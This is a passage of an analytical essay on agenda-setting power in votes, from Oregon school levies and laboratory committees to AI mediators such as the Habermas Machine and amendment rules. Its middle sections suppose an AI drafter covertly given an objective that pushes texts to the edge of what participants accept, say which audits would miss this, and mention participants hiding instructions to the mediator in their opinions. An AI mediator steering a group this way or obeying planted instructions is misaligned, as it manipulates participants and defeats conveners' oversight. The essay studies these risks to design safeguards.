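Both states let a board try again after losing a vote. This ought to matter a good deal, because in the basic model the drafter makes one final offer. Romer and Rosenthal concluded in 1979 that a drafter with several attempts should start with a large budget and reduce it after each defeat, if it cannot predict who will turn up and voters do not look ahead.

The five-member group shows why. Suppose the reversion is 20 and, on any given day, there is a one-in-four chance that the members at 20 and 35 stay home. When they do, 90 passes. When everyone votes, the most the drafter can get is 80. If the drafter can hold only one vote, it proposes 80, because 90 would usually fail and leave it with 20. If it can hold two, it can propose 90 first and still get 80 if that fails.

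Most boards made little or no cut after voters rejected their first budget. Of the 111 Oregon districts in 1971, 69 passed their first proposal, 25 the second, 13 the third and four the fourth. Ladha and colleagues compared the first and second proposals in the 42 districts that had to vote again. In 16 the board submitted exactly the same budget, and in three it asked for slightly more. The other 23 boards made cuts, but only ten cut by more than 2%. There was no clear evidence that boards learned from the size of a defeat, although with only 42 districts a modest amount of learning would be hard to detect.

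Boards probably expected the voters to change instead. Turnout in Oregon tended to rise in later votes, and in some districts the number of no votes fell even though more people voted. Ladha and colleagues also cite Daniel Rubinfeld's survey of a Michigan district that rejected a budget and then passed the same one, mainly because more women with children at school came out to vote for it. A first defeat can make the threat believable and so bring out the people who fear it most. If so, Oregon's voters gained rather little from being able to reject a text and wait for a better one.

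The approach sometimes failed. In autumn 1985 the Sandy school district cut $114,000 from its budget, mostly from athletics and teaching equipment, and warned voters that the schools would close if they refused a levy that would cost the average homeowner $14 more. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that voters rejected the levy by 35 votes, the schools closed three days later, and the district prepared to put a levy to voters for the fourth time.

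Evdokimov's model of repeated offers implies that, other things being equal, school budgets should be larger in New York, where a second vote follows a defeat, than in New Jersey, where the contingency plan takes effect immediately.

Putting two texts on one ballot has a different effect from offering them one after the other. Suppose the reversion is 20, the drafter offers both 60 and 80 on the same day, and the highest text that passes takes effect. The member at 50 would accept 80 if the alternative were 20. If she expects 60 to pass, she votes against 80, and so do the members at 20, 35 and 65. The group adopts 60, which is 20 points lower than if the drafter had offered only 80. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, derived two such predictions for Oregon's elections of 1980–83, when the state abruptly changed its rules. Voters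 should oppose the second of two simultaneous proposals more than the first, and a board that has the choice should offer only one. On this reasoning, a drafter who chooses to offer several texts at once either is less ambitious than the model assumes or expects the texts to be similar.

### Committees in the laboratory

Field data cannot show what voters privately wanted. In experiments, researchers know each participant's preferred position because they pay participants according to the outcome.

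Herzberg and Wilson (1990), in *Voting as a Public Bad*, show how the resistance that Eavey and Miller found can work. Committees of five students, seated at separate computers, chose a point on a 300-by-300 grid, and each student earned more the closer the result was to a personal target. In some committees any member could call a vote. In others only one member could call one, and her target was far from everyone else's. If the group chose her target, she earned $25.00, and three of the other four earned between $0.87 and $2.26. The meeting ended only when a majority agreed to adjourn. In some rounds every vote cost each member 15 or 30 cents.

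Results moved clearly towards the target of the member who controlled when votes were called. Several of these members got the group to their target straight away but could not get the three votes needed to adjourn. Most of them then proposed something further from their target, which passed easily, and could not get the group back. The other members held out even though they paid for each extra vote. They won concessions by doing so, but generally earned less than members of committees where anyone could call a vote. That difference was not statistically significant.

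This is well short of the favourite outcome that such a drafter always gets in the repeated-vote model of *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023). Part of the gap is due to a lack of skill, since none of Herzberg and Wilson's agenda setters tried the long sequence of unattractive options that would have led to their favourite outcome. The adjournment rule probably matters as well. The model fixes the number of rounds, while members in the laboratory decided when to stop and used that power as a veto over the final result.

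The resistance need not come from a sense of fairness. Members of these committees gained by holding out, because another offer usually followed, so a purely selfish member might have done the same. Voters in Sandy could likewise expect a fourth ballot. *Pivotal Decision Making Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution* (Caputo and Duch, 2024) provides better evidence on fairness. In its experiment, one of several decision makers chose which of three divisions of money the group would vote on, and the people who received the money could then punish the decision makers. When the proposed division was less fair to them, they punished the proposer disproportionately, even though the others had voted on it too. A drafter who has to face the same people again therefore has some reason to hold back. An AI mediator has no such reason unless the convener bears the blame for its text.

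### Which premises hold up

The best-supported premises are that the drafter alone controls the text and that a no vote leads to a bad outcome. Oregon law gave school boards sole control of the text, and their power was greatest where a no vote could close the schools and shrank when the safety net removed that risk. The assumption that drafters know what voters will accept is also roughly right, which is surprising given how often boards lost. Ladha and colleagues estimate that a typical Oregon board proposed a budget within about 5% of its target. Boards still often lost because they aimed for only 53 or 54% of the vote, and overshooting by $50 per student was enough to reduce that to 45%.

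Boards in these referendums could propose another budget after a defeat, but this helped voters less than one might hope, since most boards came back with nearly the same budget. People who refused to settle weakened drafters more than anything except a better reversion. This happened in small committees whose members had a say in when the meeting ended, and it is much harder for thousands of voters who cannot coordinate.

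These studies deal with school taxes and points on a computer screen, not drafted opinion statements, so the 15% from Oregon cannot be used to estimate how far a drafter could move a citizens' assembly's recommendations. A school board also has a known motive for wanting a larger budget, whereas it may not be obvious to anyone in the room which way a secretariat or language model leans. A convener could look for signs of drafter influence by using the New York method and recording the yes share at each vote on a text. It would be a warning sign if rejected drafts repeatedly came back almost unchanged and then passed narrowly.

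## AI drafters that predict how participants will vote

Oregon's school boards had to guess what voters would accept. An AI mediator that has read every participant's opinion may guess more accurately. That accuracy makes its statements more popular if its objective is to write a popular statement, but if somebody has given it another objective, the vote protects participants less, because the mediator can better judge how far it can pursue that objective and still win approval.

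### What a drafter's ignorance is worth

In the five-member group with a reversion at 20, the median participant accepts texts up to 80, and a drafter who knows this writes 80. Suppose the drafter knows only that the median participant's limit is between 70 and 90, with every value equally likely. A text at 70 is certain to pass. A text at 71 fails one time in twenty, and failure returns the outcome to 20. A one-in-twenty risk of losing about 50 points outweighs the gain of one point, so the drafter writes 70.

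More generally, a text at *x* inside the range passes with probability (80 + *e* − *x*)/2*e*. If it passes, the drafter is *x* − 20 points better off than at the reversion. The expected gain is the product of the two and peaks at *x* = 50 + *e*/2. When *e* is 20 or less, that peak is no higher than 80 − *e*, the highest text that is sure to pass. Going further would lower the expected gain, so the drafter's best text is 80 − *e*.

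| *e* | Median participant's position lies between | Drafter's best text | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 and 65 | 65 | 75% |
| 20 | 40 and 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 10 | 45 and 55 | 70 | 100% |
| 2 | 49 and 51 | 78 | 100% |
| 0 | exactly 50 | 80 | 100% |

Better prediction helps the participants at first. When *e* falls from 30 to 20, the text moves from 65 to 60 and the one-in-four chance of ending up at 20 disappears. After that, only the drafter benefits from greater accuracy. When *e* falls from 20 to 2, the text moves 18 points further from the median. Both texts pass by three votes to two, so the record of votes would not show the change.

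The exact figures assume that all limits in the range are equally likely and that the drafter gives each lost point equal weight. A drafter that gives extra weight to avoiding a public defeat would leave a wider margin. But any such drafter can narrow its margin as its predictions improve.

### Inside the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers built the Habermas Machine, which combines two language models with a rule for counting predicted votes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes how these parts work together.

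The generator is a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. It generates sixteen candidate group statements from the members' written opinions on a question. The personalised reward model, a much smaller version of Chinchilla, uses a member's opinion to score how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system ranks the candidates by score and treats this predicted ranking as the member's ballot.

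The system then counts the ballots by the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs and elects any candidate that beats all the others. If members' positions lie on one line and the predictions are right, the count therefore picks the median text, provided the generator has written one. The method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers members' preferences over these candidates instead of collecting them.

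The researchers trained the generator on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, in 578 groups that discussed 1,630 questions. For the reward model, they split participants' rankings into pairs (this person preferred statement A to statement B) and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers one statement to another depends on the difference between the two statements' scores.

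In a typical session, five people each spend five minutes writing an opinion. The machine runs its simulated election several times and shows them the winning statements, which they rate and rank themselves. After critiques and revisions, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

### What the machine achieved

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They trained one randomly chosen member of each group to mediate and promised that person a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, which helped them, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show how the machine would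 compare with a professional.

A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but found no difference in how fairly they summarised the members' views.

Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members chose the revised version over the first winner in 64% to 68% of cases. The researchers ran another experiment to check that people weren't simply favouring whatever came last. Some of the revised statements in that experiment took no account of the critiques, and members ranked those lower.

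Members' views also moved closer together. The gap between the shares of members on the larger and smaller sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, but did not change in groups that read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Opinions moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority, but the statements did not underweight minority views. Minority members made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

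Tessler and colleagues report that, when they removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement, which makes prediction central to the design. The small reward model also did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, mainly because it had trained on people's actual preferences. Anyone who holds such data can also use it for other purposes.

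### The same parts with a different objective

The generator produces statements the group could make, and the reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The counting rule determines how those predictions are used, and a programmer could replace it with a few lines of code.

Suppose the generator writes texts at 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 for the five-member group, and the reversion is 20. The Schulze count chooses 50. A different rule might choose the text nearest to 90 that at least three members would accept over the reversion, which is 80. Both rules use the same candidates, opinions and predictions, but acceptance is the goal under the first and only a constraint under the second, as it was for a school board that wanted the largest budget it could pass.

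The second rule also needs a score for the reversion, because the reward model's scores only compare one text with another. If the reversion is last year's statement, the convener can add it to the list of candidates. If the reversion is to publish nothing, the convener needs another way to predict when members would rather publish nothing, and the drafter would probably make more mistakes.

Even with an honest count, the generator and the reward model can distort the result. If the generator writes only 70, 80 and 90, then 70 will win. Tessler and colleagues note that the original machine had no special mechanism for producing varied candidates, beyond a check that none was an exact copy of another. If an error in the reward model moves the member at 35 to 55, the middle position appears to be 55 and the count favours a text there. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict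 less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so the same people could lose out repeatedly without anyone intending it.

The developer who trains the models could set the objective, but so could the company that runs the system, which may write its standing instructions, and the convener, which can add its own. Developers have already varied the aggregation rule for legitimate reasons. Tessler and colleagues mention that a 2022 predecessor of the machine tried a range of rules, from one that counted everybody equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. They consider the choice useful because a convener could use it to give minorities more weight.

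*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* goes further and proposes scoring each candidate on four weighted terms. One is predicted endorsement, two reward a text for covering the main groups of opinion and for representing small ones, and the last penalises it for leaving out important criticisms. A facilitator could change the weights while the model is running, without retraining it, to favour diversity early on and agreement at the end. But somebody could also change them after an inspector has examined the system and before it writes the final text.

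### How well models predict individual votes

Published tests have had mixed results, mostly with models that have since been surpassed. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Fine-tuned models predicted choices outside their training data more accurately than a simple rule that people always prefer proposals from their own side's candidate, so the models captured some of the ways people depart from party lines.

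*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that its models predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive groups best and those of groups at the political edges worst. The models also struggled to predict when members of centrist parties would vote against their group. These members often decide close votes, so a drafter whose statement has barely enough support to pass would especially need to predict their votes.

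Asking people more questions helps an AI predict their judgements. In one part of *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), participants spent about 18 minutes in a dialogue that helped them work out their own standards, and the system then built a personal model for each of them. These models agreed with the participants' later judgements 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the baseline. But only nine people took part, and the uncertainty range for the 12-point difference is 4 to 27 points.

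None of these studies measures the point at which a participant stops accepting a text, which is what a drafter near the limit most needs to know. Figures like 65% don't show that participants are safe, because the drafter doesn't need to predict everyone. In the five-member group it needs to know only one member's limit, and its estimates of the others' limits can be quite wrong as long as they fall on the correct side of hers.

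A mediated session also gives the drafter far better evidence of how members will vote than an opinion written at the start. By the final vote in a process like the Habermas Machine's, the system has each member's ratings and rankings of several earlier drafts and a written critique. A member who rated one draft highly and the next, slightly stronger one poorly has roughly shown how strong a statement she will accept.

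### Evidence that AI shifts what groups decide

An AI system can shift a group's decision even if nobody intended it to. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 people in groups of three. Each group discussed for five minutes how to divide a budget among three charities, and then each member submitted a division. The researchers gave away $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where it went. Some of the discussions had an AI facilitator.

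The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but in the larger experiment they changed some of the allocations. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, the share going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with a facilitator that asked probing questions and 3.8 points lower with one that mainly summarised. Each charity got a third of the budget on average, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators changed allocations by restating the divisions members had proposed, which gave unusual proposals more prominence.

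Participants preferred having a facilitator and reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator influenced the result. Many said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, although the balance of who spoke had not improved.

Parisi and colleagues treat the shifts in allocation as exploratory, because they designed the experiments to measure agreement. With nine charities and several facilitators, a few differences would appear by chance, though the largest were well beyond the usual threshold for significance. The facilitators also did not write a text for participants to vote on, so the experiments show how an apparently neutral summary can move a decision but don't measure how far a drafter could move one.

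Rewriting other people's words can also introduce bias. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. On most topics the models pushed the posts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. A mediator that turns members' opinions into a group statement does much the same thing, so the text may be biased before the first vote. In simulations of social networks, the shift in average opinion grew to as much as 8.9 times the original bias as people influenced one another. That multiplier doesn't apply to a small group that votes once or twice.

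Influencing people's views does not always distort them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations between 4,088 Americans and six language models with deliberative polls, in which a representative sample studies and discusses an issue before answering questions about it. The conversations shifted beliefs in a similar way to the polls, and the models' effects did not differ significantly. This is reassuring if informed discussion is the standard. But the similarity between the models does not show that they are neutral, because six models with the same slant would also have similar effects.

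The Habermas Machine's developers tested their system for slant by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no statistically significant link. They also used a model that turns text into numbers to place opinions and statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. This second check could not detect a drafter that pushes the text as far as it can, because a text at 80 is still within the five members' range of 20 to 80.

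### Deliberate placement at the limit

These experiments deal with bias that the experimenters did not build in. Romer and Rosenthal's drafter, by contrast, deliberately places its text at the limit of what voters will accept. No published experiment appears to have given an AI mediator that objective and put its text to a vote among real participants.

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on the social network X that uses X's model Grok to explain posts. They collected the claims that Grok added as context to 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate. Most of the claims about pro-life posts supported them, compared with only 35% of the claims about pro-choice posts. X publishes the feature's instructions, so the researchers could remove one guideline at a time. When they removed a guideline that called for challenging mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant.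 A single guideline can therefore bias a system that people use for neutral background information, whether or not the operator intended this.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulates participants who hide instructions to the AI mediator in their written opinions to change the consensus. The success of these attacks depends on how evenly opinions divide and on the attacker's rhetoric. The simulations show that participants can push a mediator's text in a chosen direction without controlling the drafting.

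An experiment on deliberate placement would not be hard to design. Two mediators could receive the same opinions and use the same models. One would choose the most popular statement. The other would consider only statements it expected a majority to accept, and choose the one closest to a position the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers would then compare the pass rates, measure how far apart the two texts were, and ask the participants whether they had noticed anything. The table above suggests that, with good predictions, the pass rates could be almost equal even if the texts were far apart.

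In a post on Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who see an AI system as neutral may examine its statements less critically. If he is right, participants might accept a text slightly outside their acceptance set from an AI drafter that they would have rejected from a human with known opinions. The reverse is also possible, since some people distrust anything an algorithm has written.

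### What a convener can do

#### Publishing the predictions

A convener could show participants the system's predictions of how they will vote. Tessler and colleagues suggest doing this during the deliberation so that people can examine the predictions. This helps only if the display includes the candidates that lost. If the convener publishes only the prediction for the final text, the five members correctly learn that 80 should pass by three votes to two, but they learn nothing about the drafter. If the convener publishes the predictions for every candidate, they can also see that 50 would have beaten 80.

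In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 181 people about their experiences of work. A language model then estimated how strongly each person supported three policies. Participants could explore these estimates on a chart, listen to interview excerpts, and correct their own position by pressing a button marked "Disagree with prediction?". People who used the chart found the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, even though everyone faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

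This is encouraging for a convener who wants people to accept losing. It is weak evidence of a safeguard against a drafter, because the study did not test whether the decisions came closer to what participants wanted. Parisi and colleagues also found more trust where the AI was changing the outcome.

#### Letting participants correct the predictions

Members' corrections make the machine's predicted vote count more accurate, and Tessler and colleagues also suggest that the system could ask people clarifying questions when it is unsure. Both clearly help the group if the drafter's objective is honest. But if the drafter's own position is 90, they give it the information it needs to move the text toward that position. Corrections that reduce *e* from 20 to 2 let it raise the text from 60 to 78.

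A member who suspects this has a reason to lie. Suppose the member at 50 gets the system to place her at 35. The system then predicts that she will reject anything above 50, so the drafter's best text becomes 50, which is what she wants. If the drafter is honest, the same lie makes the middle position appear to be 35, and she ends up with a worse text than if she had told the truth. She needs to know the system's objective to decide whether to be candid. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes sincere opinions and that experienced participants might learn to manipulate it.

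#### Keeping preferences from the drafter

Another option is to withhold the information the drafter would use to predict votes. Removing names does very little, since the drafter needs to know only what the positions are, not who holds them. Withholding ratings and rankings is more useful, but the written opinions still reveal a good deal. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the position that the software inferred from a participant's opinion had a correlation of 0.64 with the participant's own rating of the issue, where 1 would be perfect.

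Withholding the opinions too would stop the system from working. A compromise is to split the system between two organisations. The first would run the generator and see the opinions. The second would hold the rankings and the reward model, run the election, and return only the winner. The first organisation could then no longer search its candidates for the one nearest the limit. It could still slant all sixteen in the same direction, but it would have to guess how far to go, which would restore some of the margin.

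#### Auditing the objective

An auditor needs the instructions, the counting rule, the weights and a log of what the system ran. The Grok study was possible because X publishes its instructions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights before the process starts and sign them as a "deliberation constitution". Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and humans would have to ratify the result. Nobody has yet tested the full scheme.

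The same proposal would trace each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by deleting a contribution and regenerating the text to see what changes. This would catch a drafter who invents a position that no participant holds, but not one who writes 80, because the member at 80 did argue for it.

The law may not require any of this. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union rules leave a gap because the AI Act's high-risk category covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, but the features they studied have other stated purposes. A mediator that its convener presents as neutral would probably fall outside the category for the same reason.

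The easiest check uses data the machine already produces. If the convener keeps all sixteen candidates and the predicted rankings, anybody can repeat the count and see whether the published text won. In the example, a recount would expose a convener who had replaced the Schulze count, because the text at 50 was among the candidates. It would not reveal a generator that never wrote a text at 50. To detect that, an auditor would have to give the same opinions to a generator with neutral instructions and see whether a text near 50 appears.

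## Closed and open amendment rules

A closed rule allows no amendments, so a group has to accept an AI drafter's text or go without it, even if an audit shows that the text is far from the middle of the group's views.

Under a fully open rule, any participant may propose any change. The group votes on each proposed change and then on the text as amended. A modified rule allows only some changes. For example, it may limit their number, confine them to certain clauses or admit only those on a list. The United States House of Representatives uses closed, open and modified rules. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) describes the House's "structured" rules, which admit only specified amendments.

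A modified rule can leave the drafter most of its advantage. In the five-member group with a reversion at 20, the drafter at 90 can pass 80 under a closed rule. Suppose a modified rule permits only one amendment, changing 80 to 70. The amendment wins by four votes to one, and 70 then passes, though it is still 20 points from the median. Whoever compiles the list of permitted amendments therefore has some of the drafter's power.

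### Free amendment in the five-member group

Suppose instead that any member may propose a replacement for the current text. The group votes between the two, keeps the winner, and continues until nobody proposes another replacement. It then votes between the surviving text and the reversion.

The drafter opens with 90. The member at 65 proposes 65, which beats 90 by four votes to one. The member at 35 proposes 40, which beats 65 by three to two, because the member at 50 is nearer to 40. The member at 50 then proposes 50, which wins by three to two. Because 50 beats every other text, including the reversion, the result would be the same if the drafter opened with 10 or the reversion were different. With a reversion at 0, the drafter's advantage falls from 40 to zero.

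This depends on three conditions, and real groups often fail to meet them.

The options must lie on one line. If the five members are sharing out 100 lines of a statement among their favourite causes, every division loses to some other division in a majority vote. An equal split of 20 lines each loses to one that gives three members 34, 33 and 33. That division loses to one that gives 40 lines to the second of those three and 30 to each of the two members who had none. Amendments could go on for ever, and the result depends on when they stop and on the order of the votes.

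Members must also be free to propose amendments. Between the 1870s and the early 1900s, the Speaker of the House acquired wide discretion over who could speak. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) quotes a Speaker who told a member in 1904 that, other things being nearly equal, he could prefer someone "with whom, perchance, the Chair is in sympathy". A member who could not get the floor could not propose an amendment, even under an open rule. The drafter can also prevent amendments by writing nothing. If the reversion is 80, a drafter at 90 who expects free amendment will not table a text, because it would end up at 50. An open rule therefore needs a second provision that lets participants table their own text.

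Finally, proposing an amendment must take no effort. Suppose instead that a member minds finding the words, persuading others and holding up the meeting as much as she minds 20 points of distance from her own position. The drafter can then safely write 60, because no replacement below 40 can beat it, and a move from 60 to 40 brings nobody more than 20 points nearer to her own position. The drafter keeps an advantage of 10 points, half the burden of proposing an amendment. This is still far better for the group than 80 or 90, and the members don't have to amend anything because the drafter moderates the first draft.

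Some members can also propose amendments more easily than others. Suppose the text on the table is at 30 and only the member at 80, whose organisation has staff to prepare wording, is able to propose a change. She proposes 70. The member at 50 is equally close to 30 and 70 and accepts the change, so 70 wins by three votes to two. As the only member who can propose, she is in effect the drafter, with the text on the table as her reversion point. She could not have moved a text at 50, so organised participants gain most from an open rule when the first draft is already away from the centre.

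### Dividing a fixed amount

Many group decisions divide something fixed, such as a grant or the space in a two-page statement. David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this problem in 1989. In it, *n* members divide a sum by majority vote, and each cares only about her own share. A randomly chosen member proposes a division.

Under the closed rule, members vote on the proposal immediately. If it fails, the sum shrinks to a fraction *δ* of its size, the discount factor, and another draw picks a new proposer. Each extra round reduces the sum by a fifth if *δ* is 0.8, and leaves it unchanged if *δ* is 1.

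A member who votes no can expect, on average, an equal share of what is left, which is *δ*/*n*. She therefore votes yes to any offer at least that large. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides her own, so she pays that many members *δ*/*n* each and gives the others nothing. As the online notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* show, she keeps

1 − *δ*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

With five members and no discounting, the proposer keeps 60%, two partners get 20% each, and the other two get nothing. If *δ* is 0.8, she keeps 68%. She keeps at least half in a group of any size. Her power has the same source as that of Oregon's school boards, because voting no leads to something worse, in this case another round in which the voter may be left out altogether.

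Under the open rule, a second random draw picks another member, who may either endorse the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or propose an amendment. If she amends, the group chooses between the two versions, and another member may then endorse or amend the winner. Each amendment takes up a round. The proposer now needs members who will endorse her text as well as members who will vote for it. She must offer more for an endorsement than for a vote, because a member who amends instead becomes the proposer herself.

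With five members and no discounting, Britz and Gersbach's equations give the proposer 41% and each of two partners 29%. The proposer cannot win everyone's endorsement, because giving 29% to all four other members would take more than the total available. Half the time, the draw therefore picks one of the two excluded members, who amends the proposal. On average, the group needs one extra round.

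The delay is longer in larger groups. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a member who would vote for a proposal would also endorse it. Britz and Gersbach drop this assumption. A member may prefer to amend a proposal but vote for it once somebody else has endorsed it, because rejecting it would restart the bargaining. The proposer can then offer a few endorsers a lot and win the remaining votes by offering little. Britz and Gersbach obtain these results for 51 members and almost no discounting.

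| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | 51% | 27% |
| Members who would endorse | not needed | 7, with 5.4% each |
| Other members who vote yes | 25, with 2% each | 18, with 2% each |
| Members who get nothing | 25 | 25 |
| Average number of extra rounds | 0 | about 6 |

The open rule halves the proposer's share, but just as many members get nothing. The number of endorsers rises only with the square root of the group's size, so the average delay in an assembly of 101 is about nine rounds. If delay shrinks the sum, everyone can do worse than under the closed rule. With 51 members and a sum that halves each round, the open rule destroys two thirds of the expected value, and even members other than the first proposer get slightly less on average. These results assume that members follow one simple kind of strategy, and Britz and Gersbach do not rule out other equilibria.

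They suggest that a large body could let a small, representative committee work under an open rule and then vote on the committee's text under a closed one. The result depends heavily on whether the committee is representative. Of the ten possible three-person committees in the five-member group, four would settle on 50, three on 35 and three on 65 if they could amend freely. With a reversion at 20, the full group would ratify any of these. A committee picked by lot would therefore have a six in ten chance of missing the group's median of 50 by 15 points, while a single drafter at 90 would miss it by 30.

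### The rules in the laboratory

In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested the model with groups of five students, who divided $25 in a series of 10 or 15 elections. Four groups used the closed rule and four used the open rule. Each extra round cut the sum by a fifth.

| | Closed rule: predicted | Closed rule: observed | Open rule: predicted | Open rule: observed |
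|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17.00 | $8.30 | $13.00 | $6.21 |
| Largest share for another member | $4.00 | $6.62 | $6.00 | $5.47 |
| Passed in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

Proposers took more under the closed rule, as the model predicts, but under both rules they took about half of the predicted amount. Members voted against any first-round offer below $4 and for almost any offer of $5, an equal share, or more. Proposers seem to have learned quickly what they could ask for.

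The rules differed most clearly in the first proposals. In the last five elections, 65% of closed-rule proposals gave the two worst-off members no more than $2 between them, compared with 4% of open-rule proposals. A typical open-rule proposer left out one member or nobody, which explains why members offered amendments to fewer proposals than predicted. Proposers moderated their drafts because they expected amendments, much as they do in the five-member group when amending has a cost.

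The closed rule did little to protect the members whom proposers left out. Participants voted mainly according to their own share, and majorities who were satisfied with theirs regularly approved a text that gave the rest nothing. A comfortable ratification vote is therefore poor evidence that a statement treats the minority decently.

The gap between the rules might also widen with practice. Frechette and colleagues ran a second experiment with 25 elections, under the closed rule only, and added a graduate student who secretly followed instructions to ask for more and more. In the last three elections, proposers claimed $12.05 on average. Partners refused when the student offered them about $4, the amount the model predicts.

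The students also got better at amending with practice. An amendment needs three votes, so it has to improve the shares of two members besides its proposer. Only 53% of amendments did this in the first five elections, compared with 84% in the last five. Most citizens' assemblies meet once, so their members are like the students in the early elections, while a professional lobbyist has had years of practice.

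These experiments used students and small sums, and a loss of a fifth per round is a heavy penalty. There is also no middle position in a division of money, so the experiments are better evidence about how a group divides attention or funds in a statement than about how strict a rule it adopts.

### Why majorities vote to give up amendments

Legislatures often choose restrictive rules for themselves. Frechette and colleagues cite figures from the political scientist Barbara Sinclair in which 15% of House bills came under restrictive amendment rules in 1977–78 and 66% in 1991–92. *A Rationale for Restrictive Rules* (2017) observes that members often claim to dislike these restrictions and then vote for them. A majority has to adopt each modified closed rule, and two thirds of members have to agree to suspend the House's rules and pass a bill without amendments.

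Gilligan and Krehbiel explain this by the value of expertise. A committee can, with some effort, study a subject and learn what each policy would do. If the full body can amend freely, it will use whatever the committee reveals to write the text it wants. The committee then gains little from its study and may not bother, or it may word its proposals so that the full body learns little from them. Protection from amendments rewards the committee for its work, and the full body gets a better-informed policy, though one that leans somewhat towards the committee.

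A small example shows when the trade is worth making. The members care about a rule's effect, which is equally likely to be 20 points stricter or 20 points milder than its wording. An expert drafter, who can find out which by studying the question, prefers an effect of 60, while the median participant prefers 50. Suppose the reversion is bad enough for the drafter's text to pass, and measure the effort of study in points of distance.

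| Cost of study to the drafter | Effect under the open rule | Effect under the closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Between 10 and 20 | 30 or 70 | 60 |
| Over 20 | 30 or 70 | 40 or 80 |

In the first row the drafter studies under either rule, and the median participant does better with amendments. In the second row the drafter finds study worthwhile only under the closed rule. The median participant does better under that rule, ending up 10 points from her ideal instead of 20. A drafter who wanted 90 would also study under the closed rule, but the effect would be 90, which is 40 points from the median participant's ideal. Gilligan and Krehbiel find more generally that the closed rule helps if the two sides' preferences are not extremely far apart and expertise is not too hard to acquire.

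For group statements, the argument for restricting amendments is strongest when an expert panel drafts a technical recommendation, such as a flood-defence plan. It is weaker for a statement of values, where nobody has much hidden knowledge of consequences, and weaker still for an AI mediator, which will analyse the opinions and write a text whether or not the group later amends it. The convener who pays for the analysis might invest less if participants rewrote the result, but it can encourage expertise without restricting amendments. Gilligan and Krehbiel note that a committee also becomes more likely to study an issue if its preferences are closer to the full body's or if study takes fewer resources. A convener can therefore choose a less partisan drafter or fund the research directly.

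Banks (1999), in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules*, studies bodies that choose the amendment rule after seeing the bill. He finds that they almost always choose the closed rule if the options have more than one dimension, probably because some alternative can then defeat any text. A committee that can foresee the result of open amendment can propose something a majority likes better, and that majority votes to bar amendments. This is impossible when the options lie on a single line, because nothing beats the median position. A group that wants an open rule should therefore adopt it before the drafter starts writing, because afterwards the drafter can win a majority for both its text and a ban on amendments.

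Opponents can sometimes bargain for amendments. *The best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch* examines House bills for which the majority party's leaders counted votes in advance. It treats these counts as a sign that the minority's votes might matter. On these bills, the House more often passed amendments that most of the majority party opposed and more often rejected amendments that most of the minority wanted, so more amendments that divided the parties seem to have reached a vote. Unlike the minority party in these cases, scattered participants in an assembly usually don't have votes to withhold.

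The remaining arguments for closed rules are practical. Woodrow Wilson wrote in 1907 that the House no longer debated because "it has not the time", and an assembly with two weekends has far less. However, the delays in Britz and Gersbach's model come from a process with no end. A convener can limit amendments to one afternoon, though the drafter then gains if time runs out before anyone has proposed 50. A stronger argument against open rules is that participants who amend one clause at a time can produce an incoherent text, which promises new spending on one page and lower taxes on the next. A person or system then has to edit the text and can change its substance in the process.

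### Who words and merges the amendments

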